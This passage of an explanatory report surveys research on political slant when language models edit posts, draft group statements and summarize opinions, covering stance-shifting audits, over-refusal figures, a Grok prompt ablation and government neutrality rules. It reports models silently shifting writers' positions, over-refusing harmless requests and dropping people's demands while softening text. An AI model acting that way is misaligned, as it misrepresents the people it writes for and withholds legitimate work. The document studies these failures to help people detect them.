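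bias = average + effect of original stance + effect of the individual text + effect of the prompt wording + noise

The analysis includes terms for the text and the prompt because 15 edits of one post are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. The sample had up to 200 posts from each side, so if an editor made everybody more emphatic, supporters' scores would rise, opponents' would fall, and the two shifts would roughly cancel in the average. An average well away from zero means that the editor moved both sides the same way, or one side much more than the other.

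Gemma 3 12B had a significant average bias on all six topics in the Twitter data. It made posts more favorable to abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favorable to atheism. Results were broadly similar for the other models and for the drafting task, although a few combinations showed no significant bias.

The main analysis excluded edits that took the opposite side from the original text, because a user would probably reject them. The table shows how common such edits were for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the audit. These edits tended to go in the same direction as the average bias.

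| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving posts** | | | | |
| Abortion | 2% | 17% | 1% | 6% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | 1% | 15% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Feminism | <1% | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| Hillary Clinton | 1% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| **Drafting from arguments** | | | | |
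| Abortion | 2% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| Cloning | 3% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Death penalty | 22% | <1% | 11% | 2% |
| Gun control | <1% | 32% | 1% | 21% |
| Marijuana legalization | 1% | 26% | 1% | 15% |
| Minimum wage | 2% | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Nuclear energy | 1% | 27% | 2% | 11% |
| School uniforms | 5% | 7% | 4% | 4% |

Many rows fit a left-wing lean, but some don't. A left-wing editor should not improve posts in favor of Trump, and nuclear energy isn't usually a left-wing cause. A habit of softening hostile language might explain more of the pattern. Posts against feminism or Clinton are often insults, arguments for the death penalty are harsh, and atheist posts often mock religion. Softening any of them would tend to move them toward the other side. This explanation is speculative, and the audit wasn't designed to test it.

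Some reversals were probably just misreadings. One user mocked the alarm about melting ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral missed the sarcasm and wrote a sincere warning. The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974.

### Why a political quiz is a poor predictor of tilt

Tsirtsis and colleagues also measured each model's stated opinion on each topic by having it complete the sentence "Regarding [topic], I believe that". Stated opinion and editing bias had a correlation of 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in bias. The plotted comparison covers five models and six topics. With those 30 pairs, a rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.06 to 0.67. This interval is too narrow, because the models behaved so similarly that the pairs aren't independent.

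The models made favorable statements about atheism but tended to shift posts against it when editing. Luna may be an exception, since its few reversals on this topic favored atheism slightly more often than not.

An organizer who picks the model with the most centrist quiz result would therefore gain very little. The correlation of 0.41 is for opinions on the same topic as the edit, and an overall left-right score doesn't show a model's opinions on individual topics. If the models hold similar opinions, much of the correlation probably also comes from differences between topics rather than between models, which would make it even less useful for choosing a model. To learn how a model will treat opinions on school uniforms, it makes more sense to give it such opinions and compare its output with the originals.

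A strong enough political lean does still affect a model's edits. When the researchers told Gemma that it strongly supported conservative views, its bias in favor of abortion weakened and even reversed. As the instructions became more liberal, its edits became more favorable to Clinton and less favorable to Trump. But a model's answers about its opinions are a poor guide to how much its lean affects the text.

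### Could the scoring be slanted?

The classifiers may themselves be slanted. Their labels matched human labels on 86.6% of the Twitter posts and 90.1% of the arguments, but on only about 82% of the posts on feminism. They are also built on language models, some from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families that the audit was testing.

The classifiers could distort the results if they scored polished AI prose differently from human writing. For example, if they scored fluent text as more supportive, every edit would seem to move toward "in favor". A constant bias, such as scoring everything 0.1 too high, would do little harm because it would cancel when the input's score is subtracted from the output's.

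Tsirtsis and colleagues offer several checks in reply:

- They used abortion, the one topic in both datasets, to test classifiers built from one kind of text on the other. Accuracy stayed at 83% to 84%. This shows that the scores survive a change of format, but both formats were human writing.
- They repeated the analysis with the reversed edits included, and the conclusions held.
- The ideological instructions moved the scores in the expected directions, so the classifiers do respond to real changes in position. But a scale that reads two kilos too heavy also responds when someone picks up a suitcase. The check doesn't establish where zero is.

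The results for atheism and the death penalty are perhaps a better reply than any of these, because a classifier that scored fluent writing as support should have raised measured support on those topics too. The classifier could still err differently on each topic. For example, one post it counted as opposing atheism was a nervous joke about people asking whether the writer would become a vicar.

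The audit had no human raters, as Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced another version of each, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, as well as friendlier and less angry. In a follow-up, the researchers tested an instruction to preserve the writer's stance. The AI versions made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme with the instruction and 7.4 points more extreme without it, but the difference was not significant.

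Human readers notice a change of position that writers didn't ask for. Writers usually accepted the change, editing the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferring it to their own in 63% of cases. But text can seem more extreme without moving toward a particular side, so these ratings don't confirm the directions that the classifiers found.

### From editing one post to merging several

Editing also differs from a mediator's usual job. An edited text should express its one author's position, but a mediator works with several authors, and people can reasonably disagree about where a fair statement should fall.

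Exaggeration and directional bias would have different effects on a merged text. In the street-closure example, two of the neighbours are at 2 and 6 on the seven-point scale. If a model exaggerates their opinions to 1 and 7, the average is still 4 and a statement halfway between them doesn't change. If it moves both opinions half a point toward closure, the average becomes 4.5 and the statement tilts the same way. The directional bias in the audit is therefore more worrying for mediation than the extremity that human readers noticed, although the evidence for the bias is weaker.

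An AI mediator could slant text more or less than an AI editor does. Röttger and colleagues found smaller distortions when the AI had more of the writer's own words to work from. Averaged over 20 rating scales, the change was 10.5 points when the model had only a number for the writer's opinion, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. A mediator usually gets full opinions, which should reduce the distortion. But unlike an editor, it also has to decide whose reasons come first and what the compromise is, and those decisions could add slant.

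## How safety and neutrality training can tilt a draft

During post-training, developers teach chatbots to refuse or soften offensive material, stay civil, hedge, defer to expert bodies, present both sides of a dispute and avoid taking a stance. These norms suit a conversation with one person, but when a chatbot merges several people's opinions into a group statement, each norm can lead it to change what somebody said.

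The table applies each norm to a neighbor's opinion about closing the street to cars. The opinions and rewritings are illustrations, not the output of a real model.

| Norm | Opinion | Likely rewriting | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or soften offensive input | "The idiots on the council hate drivers. Leave our street open." | Some residents have concerns about the council's approach. | The demand to keep the street open disappears |
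| Keep a civil tone | "I'm furious. A van nearly killed my son. Shut the street now." | A parent would welcome steps to make the street safer. | A demand for closure becomes a wish for safety |
| Hedge | "Closing the street will finish my shop." | Closure may affect some businesses. | A prediction of ruin becomes a possible side effect |
| Defer to expert bodies | "The council's traffic study is wrong. The cars will all go down Mill Lane." | The council's study found that little traffic would move elsewhere, though some residents remain worried. | A factual objection becomes a feeling |
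| Present both sides | "There's no good reason to let cars through here." | Through traffic has benefits as well as costs. | The draft includes a view that the writer rejects |
| Avoid a stance | "Four of us want closure. Let's recommend it." | Views differ, and any decision needs careful thought. | The recommendation disappears, and the street stays open |

People might worry that these norms change a draft's tone, change which positions survive, or remove more from one political side than the other. Changing the tone does little harm if a reader can still tell what each person wants. The mediator could have written that a parent wants the street closed urgently because a van nearly hit a child. This is calmer than the original but keeps the demand and the reason.

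A norm that ignores politics can still have a political effect, because one side may trigger it more often. Suppose that a share *p* of one side's opinions contain insults, and that softening an insulting opinion deletes its demand a share *q* of the time. The share of that side's demands that reach the draft is

1 − *p* × *q*

If 40% of the opponents and 10% of the supporters are insulting, and *q* is one half, then 80% of the opponents' demands survive and 95% of the supporters' do. An evenly divided group would look about 54% in favor. If softening never deletes a demand, *q* is 0 and both sides keep all their demands, however rude they are. A model could also delete demands more readily from one side, making *q* differ between the sides. Then even equally polite opponents and supporters could fare differently.

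### Evidence on tone, positions and political sides

The evidence that training can tilt a draft is best for tone. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, compares base models with tuned versions. Apertus, an open model, scored 45.9 on a toxicity test before instruction tuning and 4.7 after. But its score for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) rose from 2.1 to 82.6.

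Lower toxicity doesn't have to come with a large rise in over-refusal. Training the same base model with the paper's own method cut toxicity to 7.1 and raised over-refusal to only 23.7. Two mediators could therefore be about equally polite and still differ a lot in how much harmless material they refuse.

Neither test involves merging opinions, and a model that refuses a harmless question may still edit an angry post. In the audit of edited posts in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, the models refused only a small number of requests because of offensive content. In editing, at least, softening is probably a bigger concern than refusal. But the researchers left the refusals out of their analysis, so the results don't show whether the models refused one side's posts more often.

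Readers in the experiment by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI versions of people's paragraphs friendlier and less angry than the originals, as a civility norm would predict. But readers also found the writers more confident, whereas hedging would make them seem less so. A norm that appears in a chatbot's answers therefore doesn't necessarily apply when it rewrites other people's views.

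There is much less evidence that the norms change which positions survive. Softening might explain some of the reversals in the audit of edited posts, but the audit didn't compare base and post-trained versions of the same model, so it can't separate the effect of post-training from a lean the model already had.

A direct test would give the same opinions to a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a safety-tuned version, then check which demands appear in each draft. No such test seems to have been published. The results could be hard to interpret because base models are bad at following instructions, so a base model's draft might omit a demand simply because the model did the task badly. The Apertus base model scored 16.6 on an instruction-following test, against 70.4 for the tuned version. Fine-tuning every version on the same set of good group statements would help.

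Even a base model may have these norms. The base version of Qwen 3.5 scored 27.9 for over-refusal, compared with 2.1 for the base version of Llama 3.1. Developers may now include chat-like material in pretraining, which would explain the difference. Anyone who builds a mediator on a base model to avoid these norms would need to check that the model doesn't already have them.

The Habermas Machine can't provide the missing evidence on how safety training affects a draft, because it never had a chat assistant's training. But cautious drafts can also have other causes, since an earlier system built on the same base model wrote the statement on speed limits that left out every reduction.

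The claim that the losses fall unequally on political sides is the most uncertain. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarized equal numbers of left, center and right-leaning news articles. Centrist content made up 4% to 22% of the political content in the summaries, compared with a third under an even split. The center should have gained if a norm of balance pulled every text toward the middle. A habit of presenting two sides might leave out people who belong to neither, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The model families also leaned in different directions, which is weak evidence against the idea that safety training pushes every model to the left.

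### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells them never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda (OpenAI, 2025). It counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and refusing to engage with controversial topics as possible forms of steering. By that standard, a mediator that drops a rude neighbor's demand could be steering the group, even if the only aim was to be polite.

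The same version asked models to give context on most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. It made an exception for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, which a model should clearly call wrong. On topics with several perspectives, it asked models to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

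A mediator applying that last rule has to decide whose acceptance counts. Suppose three of five group members favor a policy that most of the public and most experts reject. An overview of the topic should probably give their view less than half of the space, but a statement of what this group thinks should give it more than half. OpenAI wrote the rule for people who want to learn about a topic, so a group that wants a usable statement of its own opinions needs a different baseline.

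OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone to the context but should depart from objectivity only on an explicit instruction. Builders who want a mediator's draft to express the members' positions rather than give a balanced overview therefore probably need to say so outright in its prompt. The document also repeats OpenAI's promise never to use system messages, which are standing instructions that a user may not see, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover the system messages that other companies write for their own mediators.

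OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version is organized around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It drops most of the style rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Objectivity remains a strong default, but users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, according to 林 (2026) in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two versions philosophically and practically similar in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which focuses on what looked new and important.

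These documents state aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always meet them. One reason it gives is that training can accidentally teach the wrong behavior. Another is that a model can learn to produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. For example, a model might learn civility from one-to-one chats and then delete demands from group drafts.

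OpenAI has also published an evaluation of political bias. According to the news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, it checks whether ChatGPT acts as if it had political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional political language, or covers a contested topic one-sidedly. The article objects that OpenAI never defines bias. A more specific problem for mediation is that most of the rewritings in the table above would do well on such a test, because they express no opinion of the model's own, calm the language down, and in several cases add balance. The test wasn't designed for group drafts, and a good score doesn't show that a model will keep people's demands.

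### How one instruction tilted Grok

Outsiders can't easily test the parts of a model's post-training separately, but they can delete a line from a prompt and compare the outputs. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* did this with Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On the social network X, a feature called "Explain this post" has Grok add context to another user's post. xAI has released the feature's prompt template, which contains four guidelines for a good response.

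Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues took posts about abortion from the Twitter dataset they had used for their audit of editing. They kept only posts that were still online, with at most one per account, and balanced the sides to get 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They inserted each post's address into the template and sent it to Grok 4.1 Fast, with web search and X search turned on. Five responses per post, each containing three one-sentence claims, gave them 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labeled each claim as in favor of abortion, neutral or against it, using five labeled examples of each kind.

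For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the stance and only 4% opposed it. The researchers measured the imbalance in two ways:

support bias = P(pro-life claim, given a pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim, given a pro-choice post)

opposition bias = P(pro-life claim, given a pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim, given a pro-life post)

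A system that treats the two sides alike scores 0 on both support bias and opposition bias, however often it agrees with posts. A statistical model that allowed for repeated claims about the same post estimated Grok's support bias at 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38) and its opposition bias at 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08). Grok supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, and it contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often than pro-life ones.

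The researchers then repeated the procedure four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. One guideline was that Grok should provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without apology). Adding this guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28) and the opposition bias by 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08). Only this guideline significantly increased both biases. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

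The lack of a significant bias without the guideline is weak evidence that Grok was even-handed, because a modest bias could easily fail to reach significance with only 78 posts. The measured increase of 0.20 with the guideline is much better evidence of the guideline's effect. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so the guideline caused the increase, which accounts for most of the support bias. GPT-5.4, which labeled the claims, may have a lean of its own, but it labeled those from every version of the prompt, so a constant error in its labels would not explain why the bias grew with the guideline.

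The guideline to challenge whatever is mainstream doesn't mention abortion or either side of the debate, but on this topic it led Grok to produce more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones. A guideline to provide only context and backstory led to more neutral claims, and one to provide relevant scientific studies led to fewer.

An instruction in a mediator's prompt could have a similar effect without naming a side. "Be constructive" might favor people who propose something over people who want to leave things alone. The audit covers only one topic and one model, though, and explaining a post is a different task from merging opinions. The researchers also ran the feature's prompt through xAI's programming interface, not on X itself. But the audit shows that a developer's written instruction can cause a measurable political tilt. An organizer can test a mediator's prompt the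 same way, by removing one line at a time and comparing the drafts.

### The US order against "woke AI"

Governments can also put pressure on these norms. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

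A definition of neutrality that names only one side's ideas as dogma is strange. Trump's adviser David Sacks has said that DEI is the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). A cautious company might train its model to treat arguments for diversity programs warily. If a university then used that model to mediate a discussion about such a program, the drafts could understate the supporters' case. This is a guess about incentives, and no experiment here has measured this effect.

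In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the White House budget director, restates the order's neutrality principle but leaves out its mention of DEI. He tells agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to request basic documents about each model. An agency that needs more can ask how post-training affects the accuracy of outputs, how system prompts instruct the model to handle information that is open to interpretation, and which outputs the filters restrict. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics. An organizer choosing a mediator would want to know the same things. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

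Agencies have since taken different approaches. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts for much of the government, proposed a revised contract clause that was softer than its first draft in several respects but stricter on neutrality. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the clause would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance with the neutrality principle, and that it listed fine-tuning and system prompts among the ways ideological content might be introduced. The lawyers advised contractors to check how models with built-in content moderation handle sensitive political questions.

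After complaints from industry, the GSA removed most of that language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow. A day later, the Pentagon issued a memo with template contract language, stressing that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory.

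These rules would do little about the tilts in the table. They apply to a federal agency that buys a model to summarize public comments, but not to a city council that does the same. The order forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, but a civility norm may remove more of one side's demands than the other's without anyone intending it. A test for unsolicited ideological content could detect text tilt only if it included a set of opinions to compare the output with.

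European law may not help either. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biases like those they found are legal in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it's unclear whether they must test for or disclose nudges to opinionated text.

### When softening makes a draft fairer

Good reasons support most of these norms in a group. People who find a slur against them in a draft may well leave, and those who stay are unlikely to endorse the draft. In the experiment by Argyle and colleagues, people had better conversations when an assistant suggested changes to their partner's messages. Copying the input word for word doesn't guarantee neutrality, because repeating abuse favors the person who wrote it and repeating a falsehood as fact gives it the authority of the whole group.

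Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, offers a standard that can be used to distinguish good softening from bad. Stray proposes that, on a controversial topic, a model should give the answer that an equal percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

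Suppose there are three drafts about the street closure. The first repeats the line about the idiots on the council, and 90% of the closure's opponents approve of it as fair, but only 30% of its supporters do. The second mentions vague "concerns" and leaves out what the opponents want, and 40% of opponents and 85% of supporters approve. The third states plainly that the opponents want the street kept open but omits the insult, and 80% of each side approves. The third draft is the best by Stray's standard, so a civility norm is justified under that standard when it removes only the insult, but not when it also removes the demand.

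The case for avoiding a stance is weaker. Stray points out that a model trained to have no effect on people's votes would have to keep people from changing their minds, even by hiding important information or lying. A mediator that avoids every recommendation also has an effect, because the existing policy stays in place. Writing that views differ is accurate if the members haven't agreed, but if four out of five want closure, it favors the one who doesn't.

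Both sides might approve of a draft that is wrong, so a mediator can't rely on their approval to decide how to handle false claims. It can often attribute a claim without asserting it, for example by writing that some residents dispute the council's study because they expect the traffic to move to Mill Lane. The model then doesn't have to decide who is right. Deferring to the study would be reasonable if it is sound, but residents sometimes know things that a study has missed, which is one reason to consult them.

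Even a fair standard can affect the two sides unequally. If one side makes more false claims, an even-handed fact check will remove more of its reasons, and it's hard to call that a bias in the mediator. The same is true of removing insults. But the draft should keep each side's demands, because they determine the position it expresses. If someone wants a street kept open for a bad reason, a statement of the group's views should still include that they want it open.

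## Which opinions summaries leave out

An AI summary of a consultation often goes to an official who hasn't read the comments. If the model left out an opinion, the official can't tell, and the person who expressed it may never see the summary.

A summary of a group's opinions can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose 20 residents comment on closing their street to cars, 14 for and six against. Three of the opponents fear for their shops, two worry about deliveries, and one uses a wheelchair and needs a car to reach her door. A model could omit the wheelchair user. It could give the supporters four detailed sentences and the opponents half a sentence, or put the supporters first and mention the opponents only briefly at the end. It could also merge shops, deliveries and wheelchair access into "concerns about convenience", which makes three different problems sound like a single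 minor one.

A summary can also mislead readers about who holds an opinion without saying anything false. If a supporter of the closure suggested exempting delivery vans, the summary might accurately say "Residents also suggested an exemption for deliveries" right after the opponents' concerns. Readers would then probably think the opponents would accept closure on those terms.

### What a proportional summary looks like

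A summary represents opinions proportionally if each side's share of the summary equals its share of the comments. The supporters wrote 70% of the comments, so they should get 3.5 sentences of a five-sentence summary, and the opponents should get 1.5. If every sentence takes one side, the model can write four for and one against, or three for and two against. Either split is 10 percentage points off.

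Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, turn this standard into a formula. If *F* and *A* are the shares of comments for and against, and *f* and *a* are their shares of the summary, then

error = [(*F* − *A*) − (*f* − *a*)] / 2

The two shares add up to 1 in each case, so the formula simplifies to *F* − *f*. The four-to-one summary scores 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, the three-to-two summary scores 0.1, and a summary with all five sentences for closure scores −0.3. Real sentences often contain opinions from both sides, so Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT split them into single-opinion statements before counting.

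On average, the Habermas Machine's first drafts met this standard, since they gave minorities a weight equal to their share of the group. But a proportional summary can still be bad. A summary with three sentences in favor of closure and two saying that some residents object would be close to proportional but would give none of the opponents' reasons. The wheelchair user wrote 5% of the comments, so her proportional share of those five sentences would be a quarter of a sentence, but her comment might be the one that should change the plan. For an official making the decision, including each distinct reason is probably more important than giving each side the right amount of space.

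### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing whether people find their own views in a model's summary. The researchers asked ten questions in the United States, each to a separate group of 300 people, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether to accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five models wrote a total of 750 summaries, each covering a batch of these opinions.

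Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, with six people judging each one. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective (representativeness), how informative and balanced it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with a second summary. The judges' own opinions were not in the batches, so a low rating for representativeness might only mean that nobody in the batch agreed with that judge.

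Researchers often save money by asking a language model to grade summaries. To test how well this works, the team gave various models the same questions, opinions and summaries that the human judges had seen. The correlation between the models' scores and the human scores never exceeded 0.4, so the models' scores accounted for at most 16% of the variation in the human scores. Organizers should therefore not put much trust in a chatbot's judgment of whether a summary is fair to everyone.

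The team then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgments. On the other 900, its average correlation with people was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model. DeliberationJudge had an advantage because it was trained on judgments about the same ten questions. It also did less well at ranking the five models that had written the summaries, at least on representativeness, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.6 with the human one. Two random rankings of five items agree at least that well about one time in six.

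The researchers used DeliberationJudge to score 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their overall averages ranged from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini, or about 3.4 to 4.0 on the judges' five-point scale. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

### Who counts as a minority

For two of the questions, on President Trump's tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions each and defined minorities in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they separately looked for outliers, meaning opinions whose embeddings had few others nearby.

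DeliberationJudge gave both kinds of minority lower scores for representativeness. For people who said their opinion was unusual, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs (about 0.6 points on the five-point scale) and was about 0.02 on AI. For outliers, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten questions, the average gap for outliers was 0.036, and each model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of 0.001, so group size doesn't explain the result.

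The paper concludes that models under-represent minority stances, but neither of its two definitions identifies people on the less popular side of a question. The first covers outliers. On tariffs, the researchers looked for outliers separately among people who expected good effects, bad effects or neither, so an outlier was someone with an unusual reason, such as the person who liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. On AI, one outlier used it to help ferment kombucha, a detail that a summary should leave out. The second definition covers people who called their own opinions unusual, but those opinions were often fairly common, including simple uncertainty about tariffs. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%.

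The results suggest that summaries represent people less well when they have unusual reasons or feel out of step, but they don't show that a summary would favor 14 supporters of a street closure over six opponents. DeliberationJudge may also underrate how well a summary covers unusual opinions because it was trained on few of them, and choosing the groups at random doesn't rule that out.

### Telling minority loss from partisan tilt

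Underrepresenting minority views is a different fault from leaning left or right, because either side can be the minority. Suppose a model gives every minority half its proportional share of the summary. On the street with 14 supporters and six opponents, the opponents get 15% of the summary instead of 30%. On another street with the numbers reversed, the supporters lose just as much, so neither side gains overall. A model biased toward closure would favor the supporters on both streets.

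To separate the two faults, researchers have to test each side as the minority. Huang and colleagues did this with sets of 20 political tweets that were evenly split between left and right, 75% left, or 75% right, with 100 sets for each mix. Nine models summarized them, and a classifier that was 92% accurate on tweets labeled each statement in the summaries as left or right. The models were versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, which are far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the averages before any training on tweet summaries.

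| Left-leaning share of the tweets | Left-leaning share of the summaries |
|---|---|
| 75% | 72% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 25% | 51% |

Each minority should have had 25% of the space, but the right got 28% and the left got 51%. A general pull toward an even split would have helped both equally, so the difference suggests a tilt to the left. Some of the pull toward an even split may be noise, since a classifier that guessed at unclear statements would also push every result toward 50%.

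Training the models to summarize tweets usually increased their political slant. With evenly split tweets, the smaller BART model's summaries went from 53% left-leaning to 76% after full fine-tuning, but only to 55% when Huang and colleagues trained just some small added layers. That method doesn't reliably reduce slant, though, since it made the smallest T5 model's slant much worse.

### Left or right in news summaries

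Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, also found a lean to the left in older models, using news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. For each of 20,344 articles, four models wrote a default summary, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan kind. If a classifier finds one kind harder to tell apart from the default, the default must be closer to it. Their index is

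accuracy (Democratic versus default) − accuracy (Republican versus default)

so a negative number means that the default is closer to the Democratic version. The average was −2.8 percentage points. PaLM 2 on guns was the most extreme at −9.5, while Vicuna, with an average of −0.04, was almost exactly balanced.

This index compares a model's default summary with the same model's imitations of each party. If the model exaggerates when it imitates Republicans, its default summary will look Democratic even if it is faithful to the article. The articles, which the team collected through Google News, may also have leaned left, in which case a faithful summary should lean left too.

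Results differ for more recent models. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT write neutral summaries of centrist reports on 1,018 political events. They compared each summary's embedding with those of left-leaning and right-leaning reports on the same event. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini's were slightly further right than the other models', but differed from GPT's by only 0.005 on the similarity scale. With this many summaries, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, but a reader would be unlikely to notice this one.

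*When Bigger Isn't Better* measured much larger leans, mostly to the right. When the input contained equal numbers of left-, center- and right-leaning articles, a classifier labeled 66% of the largest Gemma 3 model's output as right-leaning and 25% as left-leaning. The two middle-sized Gemma models also leaned right, while the smallest leaned slightly left, by 41% to 38%. All four Llama 3 models leaned right.

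Only the smallest Qwen2.5 model clearly leaned left, with 54% left-leaning content and 39% right-leaning, although the paper describes the small models as a group as left-leaning. The next size up was even, at 48% each, and the 7-billion-parameter model leaned slightly right. The largest leaned right by 51% to 27%. If the lean can reverse between sizes of the same model, an organizer can't assume that a smaller version will treat opinions the way the larger one did.

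The lean may partly come from the classifier, which has to judge the politics of short pieces of text. A sentence about border security might get a right-leaning label even if a left-leaning newspaper published it. Running the classifier on the original articles, sentence by sentence, would give a better baseline than assuming each group should get a third.

The researchers also tried prompts that asked for fairness. Detailed step-by-step instructions worked most consistently, but no prompt fixed everything. With these prompts, the summaries in all three families mentioned fewer of the people, places and organizations in the articles. A model can apparently make a summary look more balanced by leaving more out.

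### Who gets heard in the European Parliament

Summarizing parliamentary debates is closer to a mediator's work than summarizing news articles, because the summary should attribute each speaker's position correctly. Ordinary scoring methods are bad at checking this. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate the problem with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.79 to a faithful summary, 0.72 to one that swapped John's and Paul's positions, and only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase.

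To solve this, the researchers score each speaker separately. A second model reads only the summary and reconstructs what each person said, and the researchers compare the reconstruction with the original speech. The swapped summary drops to 0.50 on this measure, below the paraphrase at 0.56. Three human experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and found 96% of them accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarize 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Summaries by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 included more of what speakers from left-of-center parties had said than of what other speakers had said. The researchers did not find a similar pattern in how the models misrepresented speakers. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, showed a similar bias in what it included, but only with a method that stopped it from leaving most speakers out entirely.

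This is the best evidence of a partisan tilt in summaries by fairly recent models, because it compares each summary with what the speakers actually said. But the comparison of parties adjusts only for when people spoke, not for their language or the length of their speeches. The study also found that the Claude models represented English speakers better than speakers of other languages. If left-of-center speakers used English more often, or gave speeches that were easier to condense, part of the gap would not be due to politics.

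The effect of speaking order was stronger and clearer. Sonnet 4's fitted score was about 0.46 for the first speaker and 0.17 for someone in the middle of the debate. Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favored the last speakers and completely ignored many in the middle. GPT-5 had the weakest order effect. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this bias.

Breaking up the task did help. In the most effective version, the model first summarized each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined the entries from all the speeches under each heading and wrote the final summary from those. With this method, Sonnet 4's score for a speaker in the middle rose to about 0.26, while the first speaker's fell to 0.38.

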